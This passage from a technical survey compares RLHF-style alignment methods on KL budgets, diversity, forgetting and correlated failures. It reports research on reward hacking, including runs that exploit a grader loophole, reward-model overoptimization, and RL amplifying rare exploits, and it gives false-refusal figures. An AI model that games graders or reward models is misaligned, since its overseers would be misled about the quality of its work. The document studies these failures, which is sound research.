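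| Mudgal and colleagues, length | Average length | Best-of-n and blockwise decoding, tokenwise decoding, trained policies |
| Mudgal and colleagues, dialogue | Win rate, larger model as judge | Best-of-n, blockwise decoding, the rest |

PPO never leads at small KL budgets, although its objective is the one the tilted policy maximizes. Tuning is the most plausible reason, since PPO has many settings and changing them moves its curve. In the 2022 experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at each KL. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues ran PPO-GT with a standard implementation and with one they had improved by normalizing rewards and tuning further. Amini and colleagues found that the choice of KL estimator in the penalty can also shift the curve. Best-of-n has only n to choose and no training that can go wrong, so its lead partly reflects how far the trained methods were from their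 own optimum.

How well DPO does at a given KL depends on its training data. In the sentiment task, its pairs came from the reference policy and the labels had no noise, which suits an offline method. The 2024 summarization runs used human choices between summaries from other models, and the win rate often peaked early in training. In Mudgal and colleagues' experiments, DPO trained on fresh samples and still finished below best-of-n, so on-policy data alone is not enough for DPO to match it. This is compatible with the sentiment result, because that experiment had no best-of-n curve and DPO can beat a poorly tuned PPO while losing to best-of-n.

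The conflict comes less from errors in estimating KL than from differences in what the vertical axis measures. Errors in the KL formulas for best-of-n and blockwise decoding would favor the opposite order from the one in the table, so they don't explain it, though they could affect the size of the gaps. At the same KL, one method can earn more proxy reward than another but less gold reward, so an experiment that plots proxy reward and one that plots a judge's verdicts can rank the methods differently and both be right.

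The trained policies behind these rankings are small by 2026 standards, with at most 8 billion parameters where the papers give a size. Better optimization in current systems could bring PPO and GRPO closer to the optimal curve. It could also take them to larger KL budgets than anyone has used to compare them with best-of-n.

### What equal curves imply about policies

A difference between two curves is more conclusive than a match, because policies with different average rewards or win rates can't be identical. Apart from sampling error, the gaps above are therefore direct evidence that the methods, as researchers ran them, produced different policies at equal KL.

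Equal reward-KL curves show equal policies only when both curves are close to the optimum for the reward that the methods optimized. Best-of-Poisson, the best-of-n variant from Khalaf and colleagues, is a theoretical example. For uniform rewards, it uses at most 0.007 nats more KL than the tilted policy with the same expected reward, and this excess equals its KL divergence from that policy. No trained method in these experiments has a comparable guarantee.

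Below the optimal reward-KL curve, two methods can have identical curves but produce policies with little in common. Suppose the reference policy opens 5% of its answers with "Sure" and another 5% with "Of course". Two policies each answer 90% of questions correctly, but one always opens with "Sure" and the other with "Of course". They have the same reward and KL (3.36 nats), but they never give the same response.

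Equal gold-reward curves are even weaker evidence that two policies are the same. The PPO runs with and without a KL penalty had the same gold reward at each KL but different proxy rewards, so their policies differed in a way that the gold curve alone did not show.

A reward-KL curve also describes only the prompts it was measured on, so two methods could have the same curve on the test prompts and different curves on others. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the win rates of the DPO and PPO models differed by 4 points on Reddit posts at temperature 0. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

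A direct test would plot each trained policy's proxy reward next to the best attainable reward at the same KL. The shared pools in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supply the second curve, but the experiment trained no policies to compare with it. Reweighting a pool of 8,192 equally weighted responses also can't produce a KL above log 8,192 (9.01 nats), and the estimate becomes unreliable well before that, when a few responses have most of the weight. Researchers would need another way to find the optimum for a PPO run at 20 or 30 nats.

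## Whether the outputs themselves become alike

Reward and KL describe a policy with only two numbers, so a fuller test of convergence compares the responses themselves. Researchers who compared responses found that models with similar scores can differ widely in the length and variety of their responses. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared the outputs of all five methods at matched KL. Each comparison below covers at most three of these methods, and none matches KL.

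### Measuring the difference between two policies

The most complete measure is the KL divergence between the two aligned policies. Researchers can estimate it from samples, just as they estimate KL from the reference policy, if both policies supply the probability of each response. Trained models and tokenwise controlled decoding do. Best-of-n does not, but its density ratio, n · u^(n−1) for a response at quantile u, gives the answer for any policy π when individual responses are rare:

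KL(π || best-of-n) = KL(π || π_ref) − log n − (n−1) · E_π(log u)

Best-of-4 has an average log u of −0.25 and a KL of 0.636 nats from the reference policy. A trained policy that matches both numbers must be identical to best-of-4. A trained policy with the same average log u but a KL of 2 nats from the reference has a KL of 1.36 nats from best-of-4.

A simpler test is to use a classifier to predict which policy produced a single response, when both are equally likely to be the source. If the classifier is right 75% of the time, the two policies' probabilities for some event differ by at least 0.50.

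Other measures compare a single feature, such as length, diversity or performance on tasks outside the training data. As with reward-KL curves, a difference shows that the policies differ, but a match is only weak evidence that they are the same. For example, two models that each solve 70% of the problems in a test may both be right on as few as 40% of the problems. Comparing answers prompt by prompt is more informative, but random sampling means that even identical policies won't always agree. If a policy gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, two of its samples will agree only 52% of the time.

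### Two runs of one method as a baseline

Two training runs of the same method can also end at different policies. The random seed affects the order of the training data and, in on-policy training, which responses the model samples and learns from. Suppose two openings, "Sure" and "Of course", earn the same reward, and each PPO run settles on one of them with equal probability. Two PPO runs would have different openings half the time. If DPO settled on an opening in the same way, a single PPO run and a single DPO run would also differ half the time, and a researcher might mistake the effect of the seed for a difference between the methods.

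The right baseline is therefore the difference between two runs of one method at the same KL. Only a larger difference between methods suggests that the method matters. The baseline also tests the theory, because every exact run at a given KL should reach the same tilted policy. If two runs' probabilities for some event differ by 0.50, at least one run must be at least 0.25 away from the tilted policy on that event. By Pinsker's inequality, that run is at least 0.125 nats from the optimum. The comparisons below lack this baseline, so their smaller differences could come from chance.

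### Length at a given win rate

Gui and colleagues tested side effects by training Pythia 2.8B on dialogue and on summarization, using an existing reward model to judge quality. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses from the reference policy and kept the best and the worst. They used this data to compare DPO, IPO, plain fine-tuning on the best responses, and their own method, BoNBoN, which adds the fine-tuning loss to a version of IPO. They also ran DPO and IPO on the original preference datasets. They measured KL but did not match it across methods.

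Some DPO and IPO models that matched BoNBoN's win rate nearly doubled the average response length, while BoNBoN and best-of-n changed it little. The estimated KL did not reflect this difference. In one example, three models with win rates of about 85% responded to a request to list dirty words. The BoNBoN model declined in one short sentence, the IPO model took three sentences to decline, and the DPO model explained that "dirty" is a derogatory word. These DPO and IPO models were trained on the original dataset, so their data may account for part of the contrast.

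Response length can change a lot without using much KL. If the reference policy ends a response with probability 1/50 after every token, its responses average 50 tokens. Halving that probability doubles the average length but adds only 0.31 nats of KL. Doubling the length requires more KL if the reference policy's lengths vary less, but it can still fit within a small budget.

The experiment also separates the effect of a loss from that of its target. With the IPO margin that Gui and colleagues derived, three of the losses (plain fine-tuning, IPO and BoNBoN) have the same ideal solution, the best-of-8 policy. But plain fine-tuning improved only slightly on the reference policy, IPO tended to make very long responses more likely, and BoNBoN came closest to best-of-8.

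IPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the best and worst responses. Under the exact best-of-8 policy, these log-ratios average 1.2 and −17.0, a gap of 18.2. A model can also reach this gap by lowering them to −3 and −21.2. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and in these experiments much of it went to long ones. The fine-tuning loss in BoNBoN prevents this by keeping the best responses likely.

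### Diversity and generalization

Entropy, the average of −log π(y) over a policy's own responses, is a standard measure of diversity. It is related to KL by

entropy of π = −E_π( log π_ref(y) ) − KL(π || π_ref)

Suppose two policies both have a KL of 5 nats, but their responses have average log-probabilities of −60 and −40 under the reference model. Their entropies are therefore 55 and 35 nats. At equal KL, the policy that favors text with a high reference probability is less diverse.

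Early evidence conflicted about which methods reduce diversity most. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, best-of-16 and PPO, using LLaMA 7B. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts. PPO's summaries of a single post varied much less than the supervised model's in both wording and meaning, although a measure based on logical contradictions showed no clear difference. That comparison left out best-of-16. Across different posts, PPO's summaries varied slightly less than the supervised model's, while best-of-16's varied about as much or more.

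Best-of-16 and PPO used the same reward model, so the reward alone can't explain PPO's loss of variety. A difference in KL might explain it, because Kirk and colleagues fixed the penalty coefficient at 0.05 and did not match KL. They also found that a larger penalty lowered diversity on single posts further. The entropy formula allows this if the penalty moves the policy towards text with a high reference probability. A strong enough penalty must eventually restore the reference policy's diversity, but until then a smaller KL doesn't necessarily make the text more varied.

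An early forum post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found the opposite order for another pair of methods. RLHF models had lost less diversity than text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples, much as in rejection sampling fine-tuning. The post compared output entropy without matching KL. The order may also depend on how diversity is measured, since *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based training affect the diversity of next-token predictions and of whole outputs differently.

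Kirk and colleagues also tested how well the methods generalized, and the ranking of best-of-16 and PPO depended on the task. They had the models that summarized Reddit posts summarize news articles too, and best-of-16 beat PPO on both. For models that follow instructions, PPO beat best-of-16 on every test set, and its advantage over supervised fine-tuning was clearest on the hardest new task, instructions with several steps.

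*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* by Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It covers supervised fine-tuning, best-of-16, PPO, DPO and two methods related to DPO, KTO and ORPO, mainly on LLaMA-7B. Models trained with DPO and KTO often gave less concise answers than the supervised model, while those trained with PPO tended to give more concise ones. Most of the methods made responses less varied in meaning.

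The models differed most in how often they complied with harmful requests. On one unfamiliar test set, the supervised model complied with 91% of them, best-of-16 with 74%, DPO with 2.4% and PPO with 2.0%. Best-of-16 and PPO again shared a reward model, but their KL budgets differed. Janiak and colleagues adjusted PPO's penalty to keep its KL below 6 nats, because false refusals rose steeply above that, but they did not match the other methods' KL to PPO's. Cutting compliance from 91% to 2% on these prompts takes at least 2.3 nats, and best-of-16 can use at most 1.84.

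Even with a perfect reward model, best-of-16 would have complied with at least 23% of the requests, because it can refuse only if at least one of its 16 samples is a refusal. Its small budget therefore explains part of its gap from PPO. The rest of the gap, from 23% to 74%, must come from errors in the reward model or from prompts on which the supervised model almost never refuses.

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, try to recover lost diversity directly. One version of their method maximizes entropy among policies that earn at least as much reward as RLHF's optimal policy and use no more KL. Only that optimal policy, the tilted policy, meets both conditions, so any gain in diversity must come with lower proxy reward or higher KL, unless the RLHF baseline had not reached its optimum.

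In tests on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, their methods increased diversity over the RLHF baseline in every setting, without lowering the quality scores that GPT-4o gave. The tests did not match KL across methods. The result shows that models can differ in diversity when their outputs are judged equally good, but it does not show that two optimal policies can differ at the same reward and KL.

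### Whether KL predicts forgetting

Training on one task can make a model worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. If forgetting depended only on KL, methods with equal budgets would at least forget equally. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that it depends mostly on KL. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on math, science questions and tool use, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had forgotten much less.

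They measured KL on the new task's prompts instead of matching it, and mainly used KL(π_ref || π), the reverse of the usual direction in alignment. A quadratic curve in this KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image-classification task, it explained 96%, and KL in the usual direction explained 93%. Changes in the model's weights explained at most 58%.

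In the image task, a small network had to show whether a digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity, so many different policies could be perfectly accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues trained supervised models on two arbitrary sets of correct labels and found the same relation between KL and forgetting for both. They also calculated the labels that allowed perfect accuracy at the smallest KL. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so forgetting depended more on the policy that training reached than on the algorithm.

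Another experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues tested methods closer to the five alignment methods. On the science questions, they compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on outside answers, SimPO (an offline relative of DPO), and training the current model on its own correct answers. This last method, which is rejection sampling fine-tuning with constantly refreshed samples, behaved much like GRPO. SimPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning and reached the same accuracy at a higher KL than GRPO. Whether the data was on-policy mattered more than whether the method learned from wrong answers.

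Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with a right-or-wrong reward, an idealized policy gradient ends at the always-correct policy closest to the starting one. Exact filtering produces the same policy, which supports convergence between RLHF and rejection sampling fine-tuning. But the proof assumes that each step fits an exactly filtered distribution. Ordinary gradient ascent changes common responses faster, so it would widen the gap between a common correct answer and a rare one.

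Later evidence for a link between KL and forgetting is weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO led to less forgetting and a smaller KL than supervised training. But across all its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. The paper concluded that a larger KL does not necessarily mean more forgetting. It measured KL on 100 examples, in the same direction as Shenfeld and colleagues did. The relationship may differ between models and datasets, which would weaken the correlation when they are pooled.

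Neither result tests forgetting at equal KL very directly. If one method's runs mostly have low KL and another's mostly have high KL, a single curve can fit both even though few of their runs have similar KL. Two models could also forget the same amount on average but lose different abilities, with one getting worse at coding and the other at factual questions.

### Sampling that imitates reinforcement learning

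Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning without any training. They sample from the power distribution, which gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y)^α. This distribution is the tilted policy for a reward of log π_ref(y), with β = 1/(α−1). At their preferred α of 4, β is 1/3.

Lowering the sampling temperature also sharpens a model's distribution, but only one token at a time. Suppose a reference policy generates "ab" with probability 0.4 and each of "ba", "bb" and "bc" with probability 0.2. With α = 2, the power distribution starts with "a" 57% of the time, because "ab" is the most likely complete response. The corresponding low-temperature sampler starts with "a" only 31% of the time, because "b" is the more likely first letter.

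To approximate the power distribution, Karan and Du's sampler writes a block of text, picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to the probabilities. It repeats this ten times for each block, which on a set of competition math problems, MATH-500, took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. They compared it with GRPO training on math, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

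| Accuracy | MATH-500 | HumanEval (coding) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH-500, power sampling and GRPO also produced responses of similar average length, 679 and 671 tokens. But GRPO's responses clustered where the base model's likelihood was highest, while power sampling's were more spread out. Karan and Du also measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and found that power sampling did better than GRPO whenever k was above 1. They did not take KL into account in these comparisons.

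The pass@k result is also evidence about GRPO's distance from its own optimum. Tilting the base model by a right-or-wrong reward raises the chance of success on every problem that the model solves sometimes but not always, so it can't lower pass@k at any k. Karan and Du cite earlier studies in which base models overtook their RL-trained versions at large k. The trained models in those studies therefore can't have matched the tilted policy on the test problems.

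Follow-up results from 2026 conflict on how closely power sampling imitates RL. *Power-SMC* (2026), a faster sampler for the same distribution, had the same pass@k as the original sampler at every k, while RL-trained models stopped gaining from more attempts. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) approximated the power distribution more closely, but outperformed low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suited the task. In Karan and Du's MATH-500 results, low temperature alone gained 19.4 points, compared with 25.2 for power sampling.

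Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the idea on 120 harder problems from AIME, a math competition, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO. Power sampling brought no consistent gain over greedy decoding (sampling at temperature 0). It also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12% to 22%, so the sampler or the 8,192-token limit may partly explain the lack of gain.

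A different intervention came much closer. The base model wrote the response, but wherever the two models' likeliest next tokens differed, Zhang and colleagues inserted the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of tokens:

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% | 3,248 |
| Base model with inserted tokens | 18.4% | 43.3% | 6,217 |
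| GRPO model | 19.3% | 40.0% | 6,504 |

Every response with inserted tokens began with "Alright", the GRPO model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to start with that word alone raised pass@1 to 13.2%. The later insertions mattered more, adding another 5.2 points.

The two policies at the bottom of the table have similar accuracy on single attempts, but they are not the same. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model with inserted tokens solved 67.5% of the problems and the GRPO model solved 61.4%. Zhang and colleagues did not match KL, and for the power-sampling comparison they varied the sampling seeds, not the training seeds.

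Changing 4% of the tokens uses a lot of KL. Each inserted token differs from the base model's most likely token, so the base model gives it a probability of at most one half, and inserting it adds at least log 2 = 0.69 nats. At about 249 insertions per response, the resulting policy is at least 170 nats from the base model. Raising the success rate on a problem from 10% to 18.4% needs only 0.03 nats if nothing else changes. The GRPO model's own KL could be lower, because it doesn't always output its most likely token. But for long reasoning, even when policies have matched KL, almost all of it could come from changes unrelated to whether the answer is right.

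## How correlated the methods' failures are

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured how often any two of the five methods fail together at matched KL. The evidence is indirect and comes from experiments that ran best-of-n and PPO on the same reward models, and from studies of separately developed models that make the same mistakes. Methods that learn from the same preference data seem to share their most frequent failures, but their rare failures can differ greatly at equal KL.

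### Measuring failure correlation

Suppose that two methods each fail on 10% of prompts. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of prompts. If both actually fail on 6%, the correlation between their failures is

(0.06 − 0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.90) = 0.56

The numerator is the share of problems both methods fail, minus the share expected if their failures were independent. The denominator is what that difference would be if the methods always failed together. Methods with different failure rates can't reach a correlation of 1. In *Is it RL or Data?*, GRPO solved 77.8% of the test problems and rejection sampling fine-tuning solved 66.9%. Even if rejection sampling fine-tuning missed every problem GRPO missed, the correlation would be only 0.76.

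A high correlation doesn't show that two methods share a flaw, because some prompts are hard for any model. Suppose that 10% of prompts are hard, and that each method fails on 77% of the hard prompts and 2.5% of the others, independently on any given prompt. Each method then fails on 10% of all prompts, both fail on 6%, and the correlation is again 0.56. A flaw in a shared reward model could produce the same figures, for example if it made both methods fail on 5.8% of prompts and each failed independently on 4.5% of the rest.

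To tell these cases apart, researchers can estimate each prompt's difficulty from other models and compare the two methods on prompts of equal difficulty. They could also train a policy with one of the methods on a different reward model and see whether the correlation falls. A developer who only wants to know how often both methods fail doesn't need these checks, because the rate is 6% whatever the cause.

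The prompt itself can contribute a lot to the correlation between failures. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates. When one model answered the same question twice, the two answers' deviations from that model's average for the question were almost uncorrelated. But the average errors of two different models correlated at 0.83 across questions, or at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme questions. On one set of questions, pooling all 15 models did not reduce the bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of 3.9. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this.

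Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for tempting wrong answers. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks, then subtracted the agreement expected from the pair's error rates and from how often the other 36 models in the study chose each wrong answer. They rescaled the excess so that its maximum was 1. Because the expected agreement is based on each model's overall error rate, subtracting it corrects less fully for differences in question difficulty.

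Tieman and Markou found that similarity in meaning between two models' open-ended responses did not predict how many errors they shared. The average excess was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for the pairs furthest apart. Pairs did share more errors when their text had similar sequential patterns, which were measured with a compression program. The excess was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Most of these pairs had different starting models, so policies trained from the same reference policy probably share more errors than these pairs do.

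### Causes that the methods share

If RLHF, best-of-n, rejection sampling fine-tuning and controlled decoding share a reward model, its flaws affect all four. DPO learns from the same kind of comparisons as a reward model, so if judges favor long answers, both will learn to favor them. Excess length is the best documented shared failure, but PPO tended to make answers more concise in Janiak and colleagues' comparison.

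The methods also share failures caused by gaps in the reference policy. Suppose that policy gives the only correct answer to a prompt once in 100,000 times. Best-of-100 can return that answer at most 0.1% of the time, and even a policy that used a full 1-nat budget to make that answer more likely could give it only 12% of the time. Every method with a small budget will fail on this prompt. Training on outside answers could fill the gap, but only by using more KL.

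Raheja and Pochhi sort failures by the design choices behind them. In their account, a biased reward combined with weak regularization causes excess length, offline data causes the probabilities of preferred answers to fall, and overly strong KL penalties reduce diversity. The last claim is hard to reconcile with a theorem in their survey that the best policy without any KL penalty always gives a single response.

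### Failures peculiar to one method

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so training can make a preferred answer less likely as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Suppose the reference policy gives a preferred and a rejected answer 10% of the time each, malformed outputs 1% of the time, and other answers 79% of the time. Training then lowers the preferred answer to 1% and the rejected one to 0.01%, and all the lost probability goes to malformed outputs. At β = 1, the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.01, even though 20% of outputs are now malformed, at a KL of only 0.58 nats.

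Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) saw a failure of this kind in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, where Qwen2.5 models had to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into a pair of coordinates for an audio equalizer. At low β, the models trained with DPO lost the required format. Those trained with GRPO kept it in every output, even without a KL penalty, because each malformed sample earned a reward of −1. DPO's fixed pairs could include malformed outputs from the reference policy, but not the new kinds that appeared during training. With only two samples per prompt, though, the smaller model trained with GRPO followed the format 81% of the time.

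*Rethinking DPO* (2025) proposes a bounded loss that guarantees a minimum probability for the preferred answer. Its theory covers the case of one preference pair per prompt. A fix like this would remove a failure that best-of-n and PPO don't have, but it wouldn't correct any bias in the comparisons.

Reinforcement learning can gradually amplify a failure. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on coding problems whose graders contained a loophole. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the samples exploited the loophole. Even with the same starting model, the onset varied with the learning rate, prompt order and number of samples per prompt, and it also varied between runs that differed only in their random seed. When they used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset in five more, the average error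 was 24%. Two runs of one method can therefore be at very different stages of the same failure.

The prefix scorer adds a separate source of error to controlled decoding. It can favor an opening that leads to a bad response, even when the reward model would give the finished response a low score. Best-of-n with the same reward model would avoid this mistake. Because the scorer is trained on the reward model's scores, its own errors add to those that both methods get from the reward model.

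In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026), three training algorithms failed in different ways on clinical questions. DPO finished 14 points below the supervised model on Qwen2.5-7B but 7 points above it on Llama-3.2-3B. PPO's loss exploded within 31 steps in all four configurations, and GRPO collapsed on Qwen2.5-7B between steps 250 and 500. The PPO runs used a single GPU and a batch size of 1, so they are weak evidence about well-tuned PPO. A developer would also notice collapses like these and discard the model, so they matter less for safety than failures in a model that looks good enough to release.

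### Rare outputs at equal KL

Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. At n = 100, where the KL is about 3.6 nats, a response with a reference probability of one in a million therefore stays below 0.01%. KL alone sets a much weaker limit, since another policy with the same KL could give that response about 31% of the time and otherwise match the reference policy.

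| Probability under the reference policy | Highest under best-of-100 | Highest under any policy at 3.6 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 62% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 31% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 20% |

The policies in the last column are tilted policies for a proxy reward that overrates one output and scores all others equally. To produce the policy for the one-in-a-million output, the proxy has to overrate that output by 13β. At β = 0.1, that is 1.3 points, enough for Bradley-Terry judges to prefer it to a given alternative 79% of the time. Real rewards also vary among the other responses, so part of the KL budget goes to shifting probability among them, and the error must be larger to have the same effect.

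The cap on the density ratio differs between methods. Two exact rounds of rejection sampling fine-tuning with n = 10 have the same cap as best-of-100, although a trained network can exceed it by generalizing. Blockwise decoding with K candidates per block can multiply a response's probability by up to K for each block. In the earlier example of 4 candidates and eight blocks, the cap is 65,536 with a KL of at most 5.1 nats. Best-of-n, whose cap is n, reaches 5.1 nats at an n of about 450, so its cap is nearly 150 times lower.

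### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble shows whether reward errors are specific to one training run or come from something all the runs share. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' setup with open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between judges. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

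In experiments by Coste and colleagues, the two cautious rules for combining reward models prevented overoptimization under best-of-n at every n up to 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. The plain average still overoptimized when labels were noisy. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single reward model, PPO needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. The PPO runs went as far as 150 nats, so the difference between best-of-n and PPO comes at least partly from unequal budgets. Coste and colleagues also calculated KL differently for the two methods.

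Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons instead of a gold model's labels and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five T5 models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On ordinary test data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, they ranked different ones highest more than half the time.

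Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds helped more than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n beat the reference policy 90% of the time with a pretraining-seed ensemble, 87.3% with a fine-tuning-seed ensemble and 85.3% with a single reward model. The order was the same for PPO, which also reached much higher KL than best-of-n. In some PPO runs, the evaluator's score fell while the proxy reward rose.

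Some failures survived even in the more diverse ensembles because every reward model made the same mistake, although their scores for individual responses differed. PPO raised the share of list-style answers in dialogue from about 8% to 50%, doubled the length of Reddit summaries and made them copy more from the post. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and dropped numbers. Policies trained on separate reward models could therefore give different answers to most prompts and still share a failure.

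The reward model and the evaluator can also share errors. A large T5 evaluator trained on the same comparisons as the reward model detected less reward hacking than PaLM 2, which was not trained on them. An experiment that measured failure correlation using a judge trained on the methods' own preference data would miss the failures that all the methods share.

### How reward errors reach the policy

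*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* gives bounds on how much damage a proxy's error can do. The error enters as

ε_β = β · log E_ref( exp( (r − r̂)² / β ) )

where r is the gold reward and r̂ the proxy. When β is large, this is close to the average squared error over the reference policy's responses. As β approaches zero, it approaches the largest squared error on any response. The tilted policy's expected gold reward falls short of the best possible by at most

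√ε_β · ( √C_gold + √C_proxy ) + β · log C_gold

where C_gold is 1 divided by the probability that the reference policy gives a response with the top gold reward, and C_proxy is the same for the proxy. For best-of-n with unlimited n, the last term disappears but the largest error replaces ε_β.

For example, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the reference policy gives a top response 10% of the time under either reward. The proxy is wrong by 0.5 on one response in 1,000 and by 0.01 on the rest. The bound is then 0.45 for the tilted policy at β = 0.1. For best-of-n it is 3.2, which is useless because the shortfall can't exceed 1. Best-of-n won't necessarily do worse, though, because with unlimited n it never returns the badly misjudged responses if they fall short of the proxy's top score. For small n, the density-ratio cap gives a better guarantee. It limits the average error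 on returned responses to n times the reference average, or 0.042 for best-of-4.

The paper's experiment used a 1-billion-parameter model, prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and another language model as judge. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, though soft best-of-n reduced the decline. With a strong reward model, quality did not fall this way, so the failure came from the weak reward model rather than the method.

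The shape of the error in the proxy reward matters as well as its size. Kwa and colleagues model proxy reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are more common than under any exponential distribution, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the reference policy. They prove a similar result for a filter that keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a very high threshold, provided quality has a much lighter tail than the error. Rejection sampling fine-tuning with such a threshold would therefore share this failure with RLHF.

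Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that proxy reward is quality plus an error. A developer keeps the top 0.01% of responses by proxy reward, which gives a KL of 9.2 nats. If the error is independent of quality and has the same normal distribution, the kept responses are 2.8 standard deviations better than average. If the error instead exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, they are about 0.02 standard deviations better, since a huge error got almost all of them through the filter.

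The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, but light tails guarantee improvement only if error and quality are independent. In one of their counterexamples, the proxy makes large errors on mediocre responses and none on very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then all go to mediocre responses, even though the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization.

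### Pessimistic selection

Pessimistic selection lowers a response's score when the reward model's judgment of it is likely to be unreliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The prediction error is low for familiar text and high for unusual text, and they subtract a multiple of it from the reward. They sampled from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, trained the predictor only on responses to grade-school math problems (GSM8K), and tested it on other tasks too:

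| Accuracy at n = 512 (peak over all n) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Familiarity alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |
| Both | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |

On the two unfamiliar tasks, ignoring the reward model worked best, so its errors there outweighed the useful information it provided. The choice of features also mattered. When Yu and colleagues predicted the features of a random network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never rose above 75%.

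Every test in the table used best-of-n, so it is unknown whether the penalty would still work in RLHF, where the policy could learn to produce bad responses with a low prediction error. The penalty also can't be expected to catch flaws that are common in the predictor's training text. List-style answers made up 8% of ordinary responses in Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue data, so a predictor trained on similar text would probably have a low prediction error on them. Pessimism seems best suited to errors on rare text, and ensembles to errors that vary between training runs. Both methods could miss a bias that runs through the preference data.

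### Whether best-of-n previews the failures of reinforcement learning

Running best-of-n on a new reward model takes little compute, so developers might use it to find flaws that reinforcement learning would exploit. This works for flaws that are already common in the model's outputs. If a reward model always scored lists higher, best-of-8 would raise the share of responses with lists from 8% to 49% at 1.2 nats, which a developer could find in an afternoon. Eisenstein and colleagues saw about the same increase after PPO.

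Best-of-n sampling fails to preview how reinforcement learning will amplify rare flaws, even at equal KL. Suppose the starting model exploits a loophole in 0.1% of its samples. Reinforcement learning could raise that to 50% with a KL of 2.8 nats. Best-of-42 has the same KL but would return the exploit at most 4% of the time. Finding even one example on a given prompt with 95% probability would take about 3,000 samples. If an RLHF run reached 30 nats, best-of-n would need n to be about 30 trillion to match its KL.

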